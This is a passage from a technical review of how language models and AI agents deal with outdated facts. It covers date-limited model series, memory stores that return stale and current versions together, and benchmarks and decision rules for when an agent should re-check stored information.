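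They attribute the difference to lookahead bias and think better training data is an unlikely cause. But the 2024 model was also somewhat better in general, averaging 41.8% on seven tests, compared with 39.4% for the 2013 model. Fabre and colleagues also found that newer crawls produced a better model. Some of the improvement in stock predictions could therefore come from better text.

A training cutoff keeps later facts out of a model but doesn't stop it from making things up. When someone asked the 2024 DatedGPT model about Claude Code, a product released in 2025, it invented an answer. A model trained only on text up to a given year still has to learn to decline questions about later events.

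Other groups have built similar series. *Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models* (2026) describes yearly models with up to 4 billion weights and a trillion tokens of training text. They come close to Google's Gemma 3 4B and Meta's first 7-billion-weight LLaMA on common-sense reasoning and language comprehension. *Reading or Remembering?* (2026) uses DatedGPT and ChronoGPT, which has 26 yearly cutoffs from 1999 to 2024, to measure how much later knowledge contaminates models' answers.

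A series of models like this can also help date a fact. If the 2022 model gives Varga as the mayor and the 2024 model gives Lind, the mayor probably changed at about that time. The estimate may be late, because a new crawl contains many old pages, so a model can keep giving the former mayor's name after the change. The method doesn't require labeling facts by hand, but it does require training every model in the series.

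### Choosing between the methods

The experiments use different models, questions and scores, so their numbers don't give a ranking. Each method has its own strengths and costs.

| Method | Latest facts | Facts about earlier years | Information from after the question's date | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year before each text | Small gain | Small gain, and little loss after an update | Still in the model | One training run, with dated text |
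| Fine-tuning towards a year | Large gain, if the model has already learned them | Still stored, but no longer the default | Still in the model | A short extra run |
| Text in date order | Best results on recent years | Weaker than on recent years | Absent from the version saved that year | One training run |
| Experts for two-year periods | Depends on the newest expert | Kept in the older experts | Switched off, to within two years | Several models to train and run |
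| A model for each year | Depends on the newest model | Kept in the older models | Absent, if the right model answers | A full training run for each year |

Each of DatedGPT's twelve training runs took about 2,000 hours on an A100 graphics chip, or about 24,000 hours in total. Date-ordered training produces time-limited models with less compute, because every version saved during a run has been trained only on text up to its own year. Fabre and colleagues got eight such versions from one run plus the cooldowns. The earliest versions are weak because they were trained on little text, but even the 2018 version was trained on three times as many tokens as a DatedGPT model.

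Blocking later information matters for testing forecasts or reconstructing what people could have known at the time, but it doesn't help someone who asks today who the mayor is and needs the latest fact. Of these methods, fine-tuning has the clearest evidence of improving answers to questions without a date. However, it can't supply a fact the model never learned, and it has to be repeated as the default year goes out of date.

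A model needs to learn new facts without losing old ones if it is to answer questions about both 2021 and 2024. Training in date order helped with recent facts but weakened older ones, while Dhingra and colleagues' year prefix protected older facts during an update. Combining the two is an obvious next experiment, and Fabre and colleagues call for training methods that account for when text was written. However, those dates are hard to find, and a model trained with only crawl dates could learn that Varga was still mayor in 2025.

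## Outdated facts in the memory of AI agents

An agent can save "Ines Varga is the mayor of Tarnbridge" as a note in one session and look it up in a later one instead of relying on its weights. It can update this kind of memory without training by adding another note. But if it adds "Paul Lind is the mayor of Tarnbridge" and keeps the older note, it has two answers to the same question, and the usual search method can't determine which one is current.

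### Why a search finds both versions

To make its notes searchable, the agent passes each one through an embedding model, a neural network that turns a text into a vector, which is a list of numbers. Texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. When a user asks a question, the agent turns the question into a vector too and compares it with the stored ones, usually by cosine similarity:

cos(a, b) = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + a₃b₃ + …) / (|a| × |b|)

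Here |a| is the length of vector a, the square root of the sum of the squares of its numbers. The result is 1 if two vectors point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. The agent then places the few best matches in the model's input, or context.

Real vectors have hundreds of numbers, but this invented example uses three. Suppose the question "Who is the mayor of Tarnbridge?" has the vector (2, 2, 0). The note about Varga has (2, 2, 1), the note about Lind has (2, 2, −1), and a note about Tarnbridge's swimming pool has (2, 0, 1). Both notes about the mayor score 0.94, and the one about the pool scores 0.63. The search correctly leaves out the pool note, but it can't separate the other two, because they differ only in the mayor's name and the question contains neither name.

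Similarity is also a poor way to notice that a new note replaces an old one. In a test by Yadav, new values had an average similarity of 0.81 to the statements they replaced, while rewordings of the same fact averaged 0.80. Changing a port number from 8000 to 8080 alters a sentence less than paraphrasing it does. In the abstract, Yadav reports a score of 0.59 for telling replacements from repeats, where guessing would give 0.5, but according to the detailed results, that score is for telling repeats from all other pairs, including new facts. The two averages are better evidence, though they come from only 22 replacements and 32 repeats.

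### How often the old version comes first

*StaleBench* (Murshed, 2026) measured the problem on real facts from TempLAMA, a set of questions that Dhingra and colleagues built from Wikidata. Every fact had changed at least once between 2010 and 2020. A program stored one sentence for each value, with the year kept separately, and then searched for the current value. In one example, the store contains "Peter Sagan plays for Bora-Hansgrohe" and "Peter Sagan plays for TotalEnergies", and the question is which team he plays for now.

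On 468 test facts, similarity search ranked an outdated version first 53.0% of the time and the current one 46.4% of the time. A random choice among each fact's versions would have done about as well. A standard keyword search did worse, ranking an outdated version first for 59.2% of the questions.

Sorting the top two results by date raised the share of correct first results to 92.5%. It was right for 96.7% of the 423 facts that had changed once, but only 53.3% of the 45 that had changed more than once, since the newest version may not be in the top two. A program could sort more results, but it would then be more likely to include newer statements about something else.

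### Contaminated context

Sorting changes the order of the results but doesn't remove the old versions. Murshed calls a context contaminated if the top five results include both a current and an outdated version of the fact in question. With or without sorting, 97.4% of the contexts were contaminated. To find out whether contamination does harm, Murshed gave the top five results to two language models, Qwen 2.5 14B and GLM-4.6, and had them answer the questions. All figures in the table are percentages.

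| Memory policy | Current version first | Contaminated | Qwen correct, no dates | GLM correct, no dates | Qwen correct, with dates | GLM correct, with dates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep everything, rank by similarity | 46.4 | 97.4 | 55.8 | 61.1 | 95.9 | 95.7 |
| Same, with the top two sorted by date | 92.5 | 97.4 | 32.9 | 67.7 | 95.7 | 94.4 |
| Keep everything, match the name and sort by date | 98.9 | 99.8 | 32.7 | 68.4 | 98.3 | 95.7 |
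| Keep only the latest version, match the name and sort by date | 98.9 | 0 | 98.3 | 97.9 | 98.3 | 97.2 |

Without dates in the context, sorting doubled the share of correct first results but lowered Qwen's accuracy by 22.9 points. The order of the results seems to be part of the reason. When Murshed reversed the order of the five results, sorting improved Qwen's accuracy by 13.9 points.

The last two rows give the clearest evidence that contamination causes errors. These two policies returned the same first result for all 468 questions and differed only in what came after it, yet Qwen's accuracy differed by 65.6 points between them and GLM's by 29.5. The models couldn't have got most of these answers from their weights, since without any context they were right only 8.8% and 24.4% of the time.

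Showing the year of each statement in the context closes almost all of the gap. For an agent with reliable dates, showing them to the model may therefore be enough, and it adds almost no overhead. But some memory software doesn't allow this. Neither of the two versions of the Mem0 library that Murshed tested returns the dates between which a memory was valid.

Telling a model which statement is newer doesn't always work either. In *When Retrieval Is Not Enough*, Poikarayil, Babu and colleagues (2026) gave two models numbered statements and told them that higher numbers replaced lower ones. With the latest statement and three unrelated ones in the context, both models answered all 74 questions correctly. Replacing one unrelated statement with the outdated version lowered accuracy to 44.6% for Qwen 2.5 7B and 87.8% for Qwen3 14B. In every new error, the model gave the outdated value.

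The updates in this test were deliberately false. One replaced the statement that Pierre Beaumarchais wrote *The Marriage of Figaro* with the statement that Thomas Kyd did. The models' training therefore favoured the older statement, which probably made the task harder. Real updates can also conflict with training, for example if a model learned Varga's name in training and then reads about Lind in a note. Both models are small, and the larger one did much better.

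### Wrong dates and late arrivals

Sorting results by date depends on correct dates, while a memory that overwrites old values depends on statements arriving in the right order. Murshed tested this by scrambling the dates and the arrival order separately. When the dates were scrambled, the score for sorting the top two results fell from 92.5% to 48.4%, while the score for overwriting by exact name stayed at 97.2%. When the arrival order was scrambled, sorting was unaffected and the score for overwriting fell to 47.2%.

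Late reports are a more realistic problem. When the last two versions of a quarter of the facts arrived in the wrong order, overwriting fell to 72.9%. Each context contained only one version, so none was contaminated, but that version could be the wrong one. The reporter's 2021 page about Varga could cause this error if an agent first read it in 2026, after saving Lind's name.

Murshed also tried overwriting a value only when the incoming statement had a later date. Accuracy stayed at 97.2% when the statements arrived in scrambled order, but fell to 48.8% when their dates were scrambled. In the Tarnbridge example, an agent following this rule would keep Lind's name if it dated the page to 2021, but would replace Lind with Varga if it used the day it read the page.

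### Matching old and new versions

To keep only the latest version of a fact, a program has to recognise when two statements are about the same fact. This is easy if every sentence gives a person's full name, but people often give the full name once and then shorten it. Murshed imitated this by shortening the names in later statements, for example from "Marcelo Ebrard" to "Ebrard". The table shows how often the current version came first.

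| How the program matched statements | Full names, % | Short names, % |
|---|---|---|
| Exact full name | 97.2 | 16.9 |
| Similarity above a threshold | 85.9 | 51.3 |
| GLM-4.6 decides | 84.6 | 45.9 |
| Similar spelling to a name on a list | 96.8 | 71.4 |
| List of names and their short forms | 97.2 | 77.6 |
| Same list, also used to interpret the question | 99.4 | 91.2 |
| Perfect matching, followed by similarity search | 97.9 | 82.7 |

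When notes use short names, a program that looks for the full name stores most facts under several headings and overwrites almost nothing. Even perfect matching reaches only 82.7%, because the similarity search may not connect a question about Marcelo Ebrard with a note about "Ebrard". Applying the list of names to the question as well avoids much of this loss.

GLM-4.6 did poorly even though the right older statement was usually among its four options. It mostly failed by treating two versions of a fact as different facts. The comparison is a little unfair because GLM-4.6 didn't have Murshed's list of names. A real agent may not have such a list either. The list covered everyone in the questions, and the results got worse when it also had to cover many other people.

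Deng and Sinchaisri (2026), in *Stale, Misattributed, or Late*, compared the two ways that matching can fail. They used invented messages about things such as meeting times, and gave every version of a fact the same label, or key. With correct keys, none of 1,200 contexts contained an outdated value, compared with 70.3% when the program ignored the keys.

They then added errors on purpose. When the program missed 20% of the matches, 37.0% of the contexts contained an outdated value. When it wrongly matched 20% of the updates to other facts, 22.5% of the questions lost their current value. A missed match leaves both versions in the store, so a model may still choose correctly, but a wrong match can remove a correct value without leaving any sign that it was removed.

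Finding more matches didn't always help. Four language models each recognised at least 98% of the keys in reworded messages, compared with 81% for a simple rule. But the rule never put a message under the wrong key, while the models sometimes did, for example by confusing a meeting with its room. The share of contexts that had the right value, and no outdated value or value for another person, was 78% with the rule but only 56–64% with the models.

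These tests supplied a fixed list of the kinds of facts that could change. Deng and Sinchaisri also tried 32 updates from LongMemEval, a set of long chats with assistants. For these, the program had to invent its own keys, and no method gave the old and new statements the same key in more than two of the 32 cases.

### What a bitemporal memory does with a new statement

A bitemporal memory does this matching when it writes a statement. If the agent reads "Paul Lind is the mayor of Tarnbridge," the program extracts a subject (Tarnbridge), a relation (mayor) and a value (Paul Lind), and looks for an open entry with the same subject and relation. If there is none, it adds one. If the open entry names Lind, the statement is a repeat. If the entry names Varga, the program closes her interval, opens a new one for Lind and links the two. Varga's entry stays in the store, but ordinary searches skip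 it.

MemStrata, Yadav's memory software, uses a fixed rule to detect updates. Two statements with the same subject and relation but different values count as an update, regardless of how similar their wording is. If the program can't extract a clean subject, relation and value, it falls back on a similarity score and a language model. Zep, another memory system, uses a language model to judge whether a new fact contradicts an old one.

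Closing an entry is safer than deleting it, since someone can undo a wrong match later. In Murshed's tests, closing entries was as accurate as overwriting them when the matching was good, though the store was about twice as large.

The search also has to use the closed intervals. Murshed tested Graphiti, the engine behind Zep, on 150 facts and found that it closed 157 of 179 outdated entries. But its default search didn't use this information, so it ranked the current version first for only 34.7% of the facts, compared with 46.0% for plain similarity search. Ranking open entries first raised Graphiti's share to 83.3%, and Qwen's accuracy on the questions rose from 59.3% to 89.3%.

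Mem0 version 0.1.118 had an update step that version 2.0.11 lacks. After processing the two statements about Peter Sagan, the earlier version kept only his new team, while the later version kept both teams and ranked the old one first.

A bitemporal store can also fail to record when facts were true. MemStrata has columns for the start and end of each fact's valid time, but in Yadav's tests, the order in which values arrive determines which one is current. The intervals therefore show when the program held each value, which is closer to record time. Yadav leaves using real start dates to future work.

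### Checking MemStrata's reported results

Yadav tested MemStrata on four sets of software changes: renamed functions, new settings, new versions of dependencies and restructured interfaces. Each of the 90 cases had two sentences that differed only in the changed value. MemStrata answered 95–100% of the questions correctly, compared with 20–47% for retrieval without an update rule.

Plain retrieval scored low partly because its model could decline to answer, and for changed settings it attempted only 6 of 20 questions. When Yadav required an answer every time, plain retrieval's accuracy rose to 63–85%, while MemStrata scored 93–100%, a much smaller advantage than in the first comparison. Plain retrieval then gave the outdated value in 15–40% of cases and MemStrata in 0–3%.

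Plain retrieval can avoid these errors if the agent has dates, although Yadav says that it cannot "by construction". The test sentences had no dates, so only their order of arrival showed which was newer. In Murshed's tests, a model that was shown the year chose correctly about 95% of the time, with nothing removed from the store.

The neat wording of the sentences also helped MemStrata. Its update rule worked for about 97% of these cases, but extraction succeeded only about 44% of the time on a messier set of contradictions, which Yadav considered flawed and left out of the main results. The difference fits Deng and Sinchaisri's finding that replacing old values is easy once a program has identified which statements belong together.

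Other tests support the replacement rule for plainly worded updates. *Bookkeeping, Composition, or Unreachable Gold?* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026) reports that keeping only the newest statement about each fact was enough to answer 80.25% of the conflict questions in *MemoryAgentBench*, a test in which later statements replace earlier ones. Some of the failures come from errors in the answer key. For example, one statement gives New Delhi as India's capital and a later one replaces it with Grosseto, but the key still lists New Delhi. *TEPA* (2026) describes a more elaborate way to retire old memories, but on simple updates, that method and keeping only the newest value both scored 89.0%, while keeping every statement scored 58.3%.

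### When a later remark doesn't mention the old fact

People often reveal that something has changed without saying so directly. *STALE* (Chao, Bai et al., 2026) tests this with 400 invented scenarios. In each, a user mentions something early in a series of chats, and a later remark implies that it is no longer true. Both remarks are hidden among unrelated chats, for a total of up to 150,000 tokens.

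In half of the scenarios, the two remarks concern the same thing. For example, a user says that they live in Seattle and later mentions setting up utilities in a new Portland apartment. In the other half, a change in one thing affects another. For example, a user says that they cycle to work every day and later says that they broke a leg playing basketball, so a plan for this week's commute shouldn't include cycling.

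Chao and colleagues asked three kinds of question about each scenario. A direct question is about whether the old fact still holds ("Does the user still commute by cycling?"). A question with a false premise is based on the old fact, such as a request for a maintenance plan because the user cycles daily. A practical request mentions neither remark but depends on the new situation ("Can you suggest a commute plan for this week?"). The table gives the percentage of correct answers, first when the remarks concern the same thing and then when a change to one thing affects another.

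| System | Direct question | False premise | Practical request | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92 / 69 | 30 / 14 | 71 / 55 | 55.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 35 / 9 | 2 / 2 | 29 / 17 | 15.7 |
| LightMem | 52.5 / 21.5 | 1 / 0.5 | 23.5 / 7.5 | 17.8 |
| Zep | 10 / 3 | 0 / 1 | 19 / 3 | 6.0 |
| CUPMEM | 91 / 89 | 78 / 75 | 32 / 43 | 68.0 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best score of the ordinary models. It usually identified a fact as outdated when asked directly, but it answered most questions that assumed the old fact as if that fact were still true. The memory systems, including Zep, all used GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024 that scored 8.7% on its own. Zep's 6.0% is therefore a poor guide to how it would do with a stronger model.

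LightMem's errors show that finding the new remark isn't enough to answer correctly. The new remark was among its search results for 67.8% of the practical requests, but LightMem got 78.6% of those wrong. When it stored a new remark, the old one was among the three memories closest to it 60.5% of the time. LightMem classified only 3.3% of these old memories as needing an update.

Some of STALE's expected conclusions are debatable. In one example, a user who has got used to the pace of life in Portland later finds a bark scorpion in a boot, driven indoors by dry heat. Chao and colleagues conclude that the user has left Portland, but the user might be on holiday. The memory about cycling may also become right again once the broken leg heals, but STALE doesn't test whether a system would restore it, because each scenario has only one change.

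### CUPMEM and later attempts

Chao and colleagues built CUPMEM, a prototype that checks old memories as soon as a new remark arrives. It sorts memories into areas of the user's life and uses a language model to identify the areas the remark could affect. A move to another city, for example, could affect the user's commute. For each memory in those areas, the model decides whether to keep it, mark it as stale, replace it or mark the current value as unknown. When a question depends on a stale memory still being true, CUPMEM rejects the premise.

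The CUPMEM prototype raised GPT-4o-mini's overall score on the test from 8.7% to 68.0%. It was much better than Gemini 3.1 Pro at rejecting false premises but worse at handling practical requests. The same researchers designed both CUPMEM and the test, though they say they fixed the prototype's categories before the evaluation and developed them separately from the test's topics.

In *When Memory Updates but Behavior Does Not*, Sun and He (2026) tested a newer model, Claude Sonnet 5, on all 400 scenarios. It scored 39.5% when given only retrieved excerpts, partly because the search found both the old and the new remark in only 58% of the scenarios. The score is therefore hard to compare with that of Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had the whole history in its context.

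Sun and He then added a check on the model's draft answer, which raised the score to 73.6%. Their program lists what has changed in the user's life and tests whether the draft fits each new value. Starting from the changes matters because an answer can depend on an outdated fact without stating it. For example, a weekend plan can list places in Seattle without saying that the user lives there. When GPT-5.5 checked only the assumptions it could find in a draft, it caught the outdated one in 38% of the practical requests.

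The check also interferes when nothing has changed. In cases without a conflict, the full version rewrote 80% of the answers, mostly to ask the user to confirm something. A version that made only definite repairs rewrote 3% and still scored 72.3% on STALE. These tests all predate the strongest models of late 2026, so current models may score higher than 55.2% and 73.6%.

### Fixed rules and inference

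MemStrata's success is consistent with Zep's low score on STALE because the two results come from different problems. "Ines Varga is the mayor of Tarnbridge" and "Paul Lind is the mayor of Tarnbridge" have the same subject and relation, so a fixed rule can replace one with the other. For the user who moved to Portland, the rule works only if the program first turns "setting up utilities in my new apartment" into a statement about where the user lives. For the cyclist, even perfect extraction isn't enough, because the broken leg and the commute are different facts and the program has to work out that the injury affects the commute.

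In *TRACE*, Xiong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared both approaches on the same test. They adapted the STALE scenarios in which one change affects another. In their version, an agent leaves a team, four other agents change the shared situation, and the first agent returns with its old memories. They compared their own reconstruction of MemStrata with a baseline called Static and with TRACE, which uses a language model to look for events that might undermine a saved memory and then checks each event. The table gives overall accuracy in per cent.

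| Model | Static | MemStrata | TRACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 122B | 28.3 | 28.7 | 52.3 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 70.3 | 64.8 | 88.8 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 22.1 | 26.0 | 54.4 |

MemStrata's rule made little difference with Qwen, helped slightly with DeepSeek and did worse than the baseline with Gemini. TRACE did much better with all three. Removing TRACE's search for indirect effects lowered Qwen's score by 25.8 points. TRACE had no consistent advantage on Memora, a second benchmark, in which new information explicitly replaces old, so the extra inference helped mainly when the connection was hidden.

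Inference also uses more tokens. On a smaller set of scenarios with Qwen, CUPMEM scored 80.6%, TRACE 58.9% and MemStrata 31.1%. CUPMEM used about 2 million tokens per scenario, TRACE about 500,000 and the lighter methods about 217,000. An agent could use a fixed rule for facts such as software versions and office-holders and run the token-heavy checks only on remarks that might have wider effects, but it would still need a way to recognise those remarks.

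### Tracking which memories depend on others

If an agent recorded how its memories depend on one another, it wouldn't have to work out every consequence of a change from scratch. *PACMI* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a system that stores these links and follows them when something changes. For example, if a user moves from Sydney to San Francisco, the memory that the user lives in Sydney is outdated, and the agent's assumptions about the user's commute and its restaurant suggestions may be too.

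The idea goes back to the "truth maintenance systems" of 1970s AI, which withdrew conclusions when their premises failed. PACMI keeps every memory and decision, but marks a replaced memory as superseded, a memory that the replaced one directly supported as needing verification, and a decision based on that second memory as useful only for questions about the past. Before answering, it also checks whether the question assumes a superseded fact.

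Wang and colleagues tested PACMI on 100 cases, each with six memories, one new piece of evidence and three questions. PACMI answered 99% of the questions correctly, compared with 90% for the next best method. Both methods got every question about the current or past situation right. They differed only on questions with a false premise, where PACMI scored 97% and the other method 71%.

The check for false premises seems to explain most of this lead. Without it, PACMI made 50 errors instead of 3 on the 100 questions with a false premise. Without the step that follows links between memories, it made 11 errors instead of 3 on all 300 questions, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.057). The test may also be too small to show the value of this step. With only six memories per case and room for five entries in the context, the model could usually see the new evidence without it.

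PACMI doesn't address the hardest part of STALE, which is discovering that one fact affects another, such as that a broken leg affects a commute. In PACMI's test, people supplied the links between the original memories. Every case also had the same chain of three memories, and all the linked memories really were affected. The test therefore can't show whether PACMI would discard a memory that should be kept, such as a restaurant recommendation that the user still wants for visits to Sydney. Nor does the comparison show that PACMI is better than CUPMEM, because the "CUPMem-style" method it includes doesn't trace indirect effects as CUPMEM does.

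PACMI gives a good reason to keep old memories. A method in which a language model rewrote memories in place answered only 42% of the questions about the past correctly, because it had often lost the earlier value. Wang and colleagues propose testing whether following links is useful in practice by comparing perfect links with links inferred by a language model and with links that have a known share of errors.

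## When an agent should check again

An agent that has stored Varga's name can look it up again before using it, but every lookup takes time and money. A check is worthwhile when

probability that the value is stale × loss from acting on a stale value > cost of the check

### How much risk to accept

Suppose an agent is about to address a letter to the mayor of Tarnbridge. Writing to the wrong person would cost 20 and a check costs 1, in any unit. The agent should check once the risk that the name is stale passes 1/20, or 5%. If mayors stay for four years on average and the constant-rate model holds, the risk after t years is 1 − e^(−0.25t), which reaches 5% after about 75 days. In general, with a loss L, a cost c and a change rate λ, the limit is

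t = −ln(1 − c/L)/λ

The limit varies widely with the loss and the change rate. The cost of a check is 1 in every row of this table.

| Use | Average duration of a value | Loss if stale | Acceptable risk | Time until a check is due |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mayor's name in casual conversation | 4 years | 2 | 50% | 2.8 years |
| Mayor's name on a letter | 4 years | 20 | 5% | 75 days |
| Mayor's name on an irreversible payment | 4 years | 2,000 | 0.05% | 18 hours |
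| Share price | 1 minute | 20 | 5% | 3 seconds |

These times are only as accurate as the estimate of the average duration. If mayors actually stay for two years or eight on average, the 75 days become 37 or 150. The 75 days also start at the date of the evidence, so for a name taken from the reporter's page of June 2021, they ended by mid-September 2021. For a post with fixed terms, the agent should instead check after each scheduled election.

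Checking the share price often may not be enough. *Don't Sleep, Keep Watch* (2026), a study of agents that operate a computer through its screen, defines a stale action as one that was valid for the screen the agent saw but not for the screen on which it takes effect. If an agent takes ten seconds between reading the price and placing an order, the price will have changed by then in 15% of cases, however often the agent checks. The agent would do better to place an order that goes through only at an acceptable price. The rule also treats every change as equally harmful, although a one-cent change in the price seldom matters.

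### Checks that cannot change the decision

The rule assumes that a check always gives the right answer, but real checks can fail, for example when a server returns an error page marked as a success. An agent can also decline to act, which has its own drawbacks. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) analyze both complications in *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?*. In their example, an agent stored a shipping address sixty days ago. The agent can reasonably use the address unchecked for routine documents, but it should confirm the address before shipping something valuable, and decline to ship if it can't.

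To see why, suppose the address has a 10% chance of being wrong, a check costs 1 and gives the right answer 90% of the time, and declining costs 5. A check that confirms the address lowers the risk to 1.2%, and one that contradicts it raises the risk to 50%. With these invented numbers, their formulas give three ranges:

- If a wrong shipment would cost less than about 21, the agent should go ahead without checking.
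- Between about 21 and 310, it should check.
- Above about 310, it should decline without checking.

At a loss of 500, the agent should decline without checking. Even if the check confirmed the address, the expected loss from acting on it would be 6, which is more than the 5 for declining, so the agent would decline whatever the check showed. If the check were always right, it would be worth making however high the loss.

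Wang, Wang and colleagues built these calculations into AMV-Guard, a program that reviews an agent's proposed actions. It identifies the stored facts an action depends on, estimates the risk that each is wrong, and picks the checks most likely to be worth doing. The team compared it with simpler policies in two simulated environments, after changing some of the facts the agents had stored. "Static" is a version of AMV-Guard that doesn't adapt its checks as results come in.

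| Policy | ToolSandbox: cost of checks | ToolSandbox: harmful actions | ToolSandbox: tasks completed | AppWorld: cost of checks | AppWorld: harmful actions | AppWorld: tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never check | 0 | 66.7% | 68.2% | 0 | 19.0% | 35.5% |
| Check everything | 1.98 | 23.7% | 74.6% | 5.60 | 6.3% | 11.0% |
| Static | 1.84 | 0% | 72.3% | 2.66 | 8.4% | 30.5% |
| AMV-Guard | 1.22 | 0% | 73.9% | 2.09 | 7.9% | 28.0% |

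In ToolSandbox, AMV-Guard reduced the overhead of checking by a third compared with the static version and still let every safe action through. But two thirds of the proposed actions there would have done harm, far more than a real agent should face, so the reduction may not carry over to real use. In AppWorld, agents completed fewer tasks under every policy with checks than they did without checks, and checking everything cut the completion rate by more than two thirds.

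The clearest evidence for the rule comes from an experiment that changed only the size of the loss. AMV-Guard checked 0% of the low-loss cases, 15.8% of the medium-loss cases and 62.8% of the high-loss cases. It never went ahead with a harmful action in the high-loss cases, while the same program without information about losses did so in 64.2% of them.

### Spreading a limited number of checks

An agent with many stored facts and few tool calls must also choose which facts to check. Designers of web crawlers faced this problem in the 1990s, and the obvious answer, visiting pages in proportion to how often they change, turned out to be wrong. Cho and Garcia-Molina, in *Synchronizing a database to Improve Freshness*, define freshness as the share of stored copies that match the live pages, averaged over time. If a page changes at a constant rate λ and a crawler visits it f times a day at regular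 intervals, its freshness is

F = (1 − e^(−λ/f)) / (λ/f)

A crawler that visits a page as often as the page changes has a correct copy only 63% of the time. To reach 80%, it must visit about twice as often.

In one of their examples, one page changes nine times a day and another once a day. For a crawler with ten visits a day, the formula gives these results:

| Visits to fast and slow page | Fast page fresh | Slow page fresh | Average |
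|---|---|---|---|
| 9 and 1 (in proportion to changes) | 63.2% | 63.2% | 63.2% |
| 5 and 5 (evenly) | 46.4% | 90.6% | 68.5% |
| 7 and 3 (best whole numbers) | 56.3% | 85.0% | 70.7% |

Visiting both pages equally often works better because a new copy of the slow page stays correct for much longer. Moving four visits from the fast page to the slow one lowers the fast page's freshness by 17 points and raises the slow page's by 27. Cho and Garcia-Molina prove that equal visits do at least as well as visits in proportion to how often each page changes, for any mix of change rates.

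The best schedule can even skip the pages that change fastest. For five pages that change 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 times a day and a budget of five visits a day, the best schedule visits them 1.15, 1.36, 1.35, 1.14 and 0 times a day, respectively. But if the goal is instead to minimise how long copies have been out of date, the best schedule visits faster-changing pages slightly more often, from 0.84 times a day for the slowest to 1.09 for the fastest.

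The result applies to an agent that refreshes its notes overnight without knowing what users will ask, as long as all the notes matter equally, but not to an agent that is about to act. Suppose an agent has one tool call left before it sends a message containing a mayor's name from 75 days ago and a share price from an hour ago, and an error in either would do the same harm. The agent should check the price, because it is almost certainly out of date, while the name has only a 5% chance of being so. A crawler with a single visit would choose the mayor's page, because it benefits from every hour that a copy stays correct, whereas the agent needs the price to be right only when it acts.

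A source can also announce its changes, so that nobody has to keep checking for them. *A Scalable Crawling Algorithm Utilizing Noisy Change-Indicating Signals* (2025) cites an estimate that up to 53% of search engines' crawling traffic goes to pages that haven't changed. This waste has led to efforts to have web servers signal when their pages change.

Song and Cai (2026), in *Ask the World Before Acting*, tested how an agent should spend a limited number of checks. Their agent, based on the 2024 model GPT-4o mini, worked in simulated environments that changed during the task, and each check took a step. Their program, EnvProbe, scores each stored fact by adding up four things: its importance to the task, its connection to the next action, the time since the last check and the model's stated uncertainty.

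In tasks with tools that depend on one another, 43.1% of the agent's stored facts were correct at the end with EnvProbe, compared with 31.3% when it checked at regular intervals. Leaving importance out of the score lowered this figure by 15.9 points, while leaving out the time since the last check lowered it by only 2.6. The second result is a weak test of staleness because the score counts steps since the last check but doesn't include how fast each fact changes. EnvProbe also adds the four parts of its score, whereas the decision rule multiplies risk by loss. EnvProbe would therefore give a high score to an important fact that can never change, even though checking it would be pointless.

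More accurate information did not always help the agent finish its task. Leaving out the model's uncertainty raised the share of correct facts to 48.8% but cut task success from 20.5% to 8.2%. Song and Cai attribute such trade-offs to checks using up steps needed for the task.

### TicToc: choosing between an old result and a new call

These systems calculate when to check, but most agents leave the decision to the language model. Cheng, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues (2025) introduced TicToc in *Temporal Blindness in Multi-Turn LLM Agents* to test whether models make this decision as people would. The first version, from October 2025, had 34 scenarios. The July 2026 version, published as *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind*, has 76, ranging from lists of UN members to parcel tracking and intensive-care monitors.

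GPT-4o wrote the conversations from handmade examples, and another model and human reviewers removed faulty ones, leaving 1,864. In each, an assistant calls a tool, and the user later asks something that the earlier result could answer if it still holds. The researchers made three copies of every conversation with different gaps before the last question. The average gaps depend on how fast the information changes:

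| Type of information | Short gap | Medium gap | Long gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow, such as baggage rules | 3 minutes | 3 days | 3 months |
| Medium, such as hotel rooms | 3 minutes | 3 hours | 3 days |
| Fast, such as auction prices | 3 seconds | 3 minutes | 3 hours |

Students and paid online workers judged whether the assistant should answer directly or call the tool again. The researchers discarded the cases without a clear preference, which left 3,016 of the 5,592 copies. People preferred a new call in 1,112 of these and a direct answer in 1,904, according to a summary by one of the researchers.

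The main score gives both groups equal weight, so a model that always calls the tool, never calls it, or guesses gets 50%. This matters because the mix of cases changed between versions. Always calling the tool would have matched the human choice in 83% of the clear cases in the first version but 37% in the second.

Without timestamps, the 18 models had no way to tell a three-second gap from a three-hour one, so they did about as well as chance, with the best just above 55%. With a timestamp on every message, no model scored above 65%. Most models called the tool more often in both groups, including the one where people preferred a direct answer.

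Scores rose by at most four points when the researchers wrote the gap into the message, as in "2 minutes passed", so subtracting one time from another was not the models' main difficulty. Models also called tools more often in longer conversations, even when the gaps were similar, as if they were judging elapsed time by the number of messages. Step-by-step reasoning made little difference to the Qwen3 models, whose written reasoning included a timestamp in fewer than 4% of cases.

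A general reminder to "be aware of the time elapsed" had almost no effect. A longer prompt with worked examples clearly helped OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini but few of the other models. In one example, the agent should measure a plant's soil again after four days but not after five minutes.

Training the models with direct preference optimization (DPO) worked better. DPO takes pairs of responses and makes the preferred one more probable relative to the other. The researchers trained five models with up to 8 billion weights on 50 scenarios and tested them on the other 26, and all five improved greatly. The test scenarios were new, so the models can't simply have memorised answers, but the test conversations had the same style and the same standard gaps as the training ones.

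One error in the paper could have reversed all these results. The researchers record preferences from 0 (answer directly) to 3 (call the tool), but describe average scores below 0.5 as favouring the tool. If the data labels were reversed too, a reported 65% would really be 35%. The prompting results suggest that only the description is wrong. The examples in the longer prompt tell models to call the tool after a long gap. If the labels were reversed, following those examples would have lowered the scores of o3 and o4-mini.

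### Whether human preference is the right standard

TicToc's annotators saw the conversation and the time gap, but they didn't know what a call would cost, how much harm a stale answer would do, or whether the information had really changed. The fast scenarios include restaurant waiting times and patients' vital signs. Even if both change at the same rate, a mistake about a patient can do far more harm, so under the decision rule an agent should check vital signs more often.

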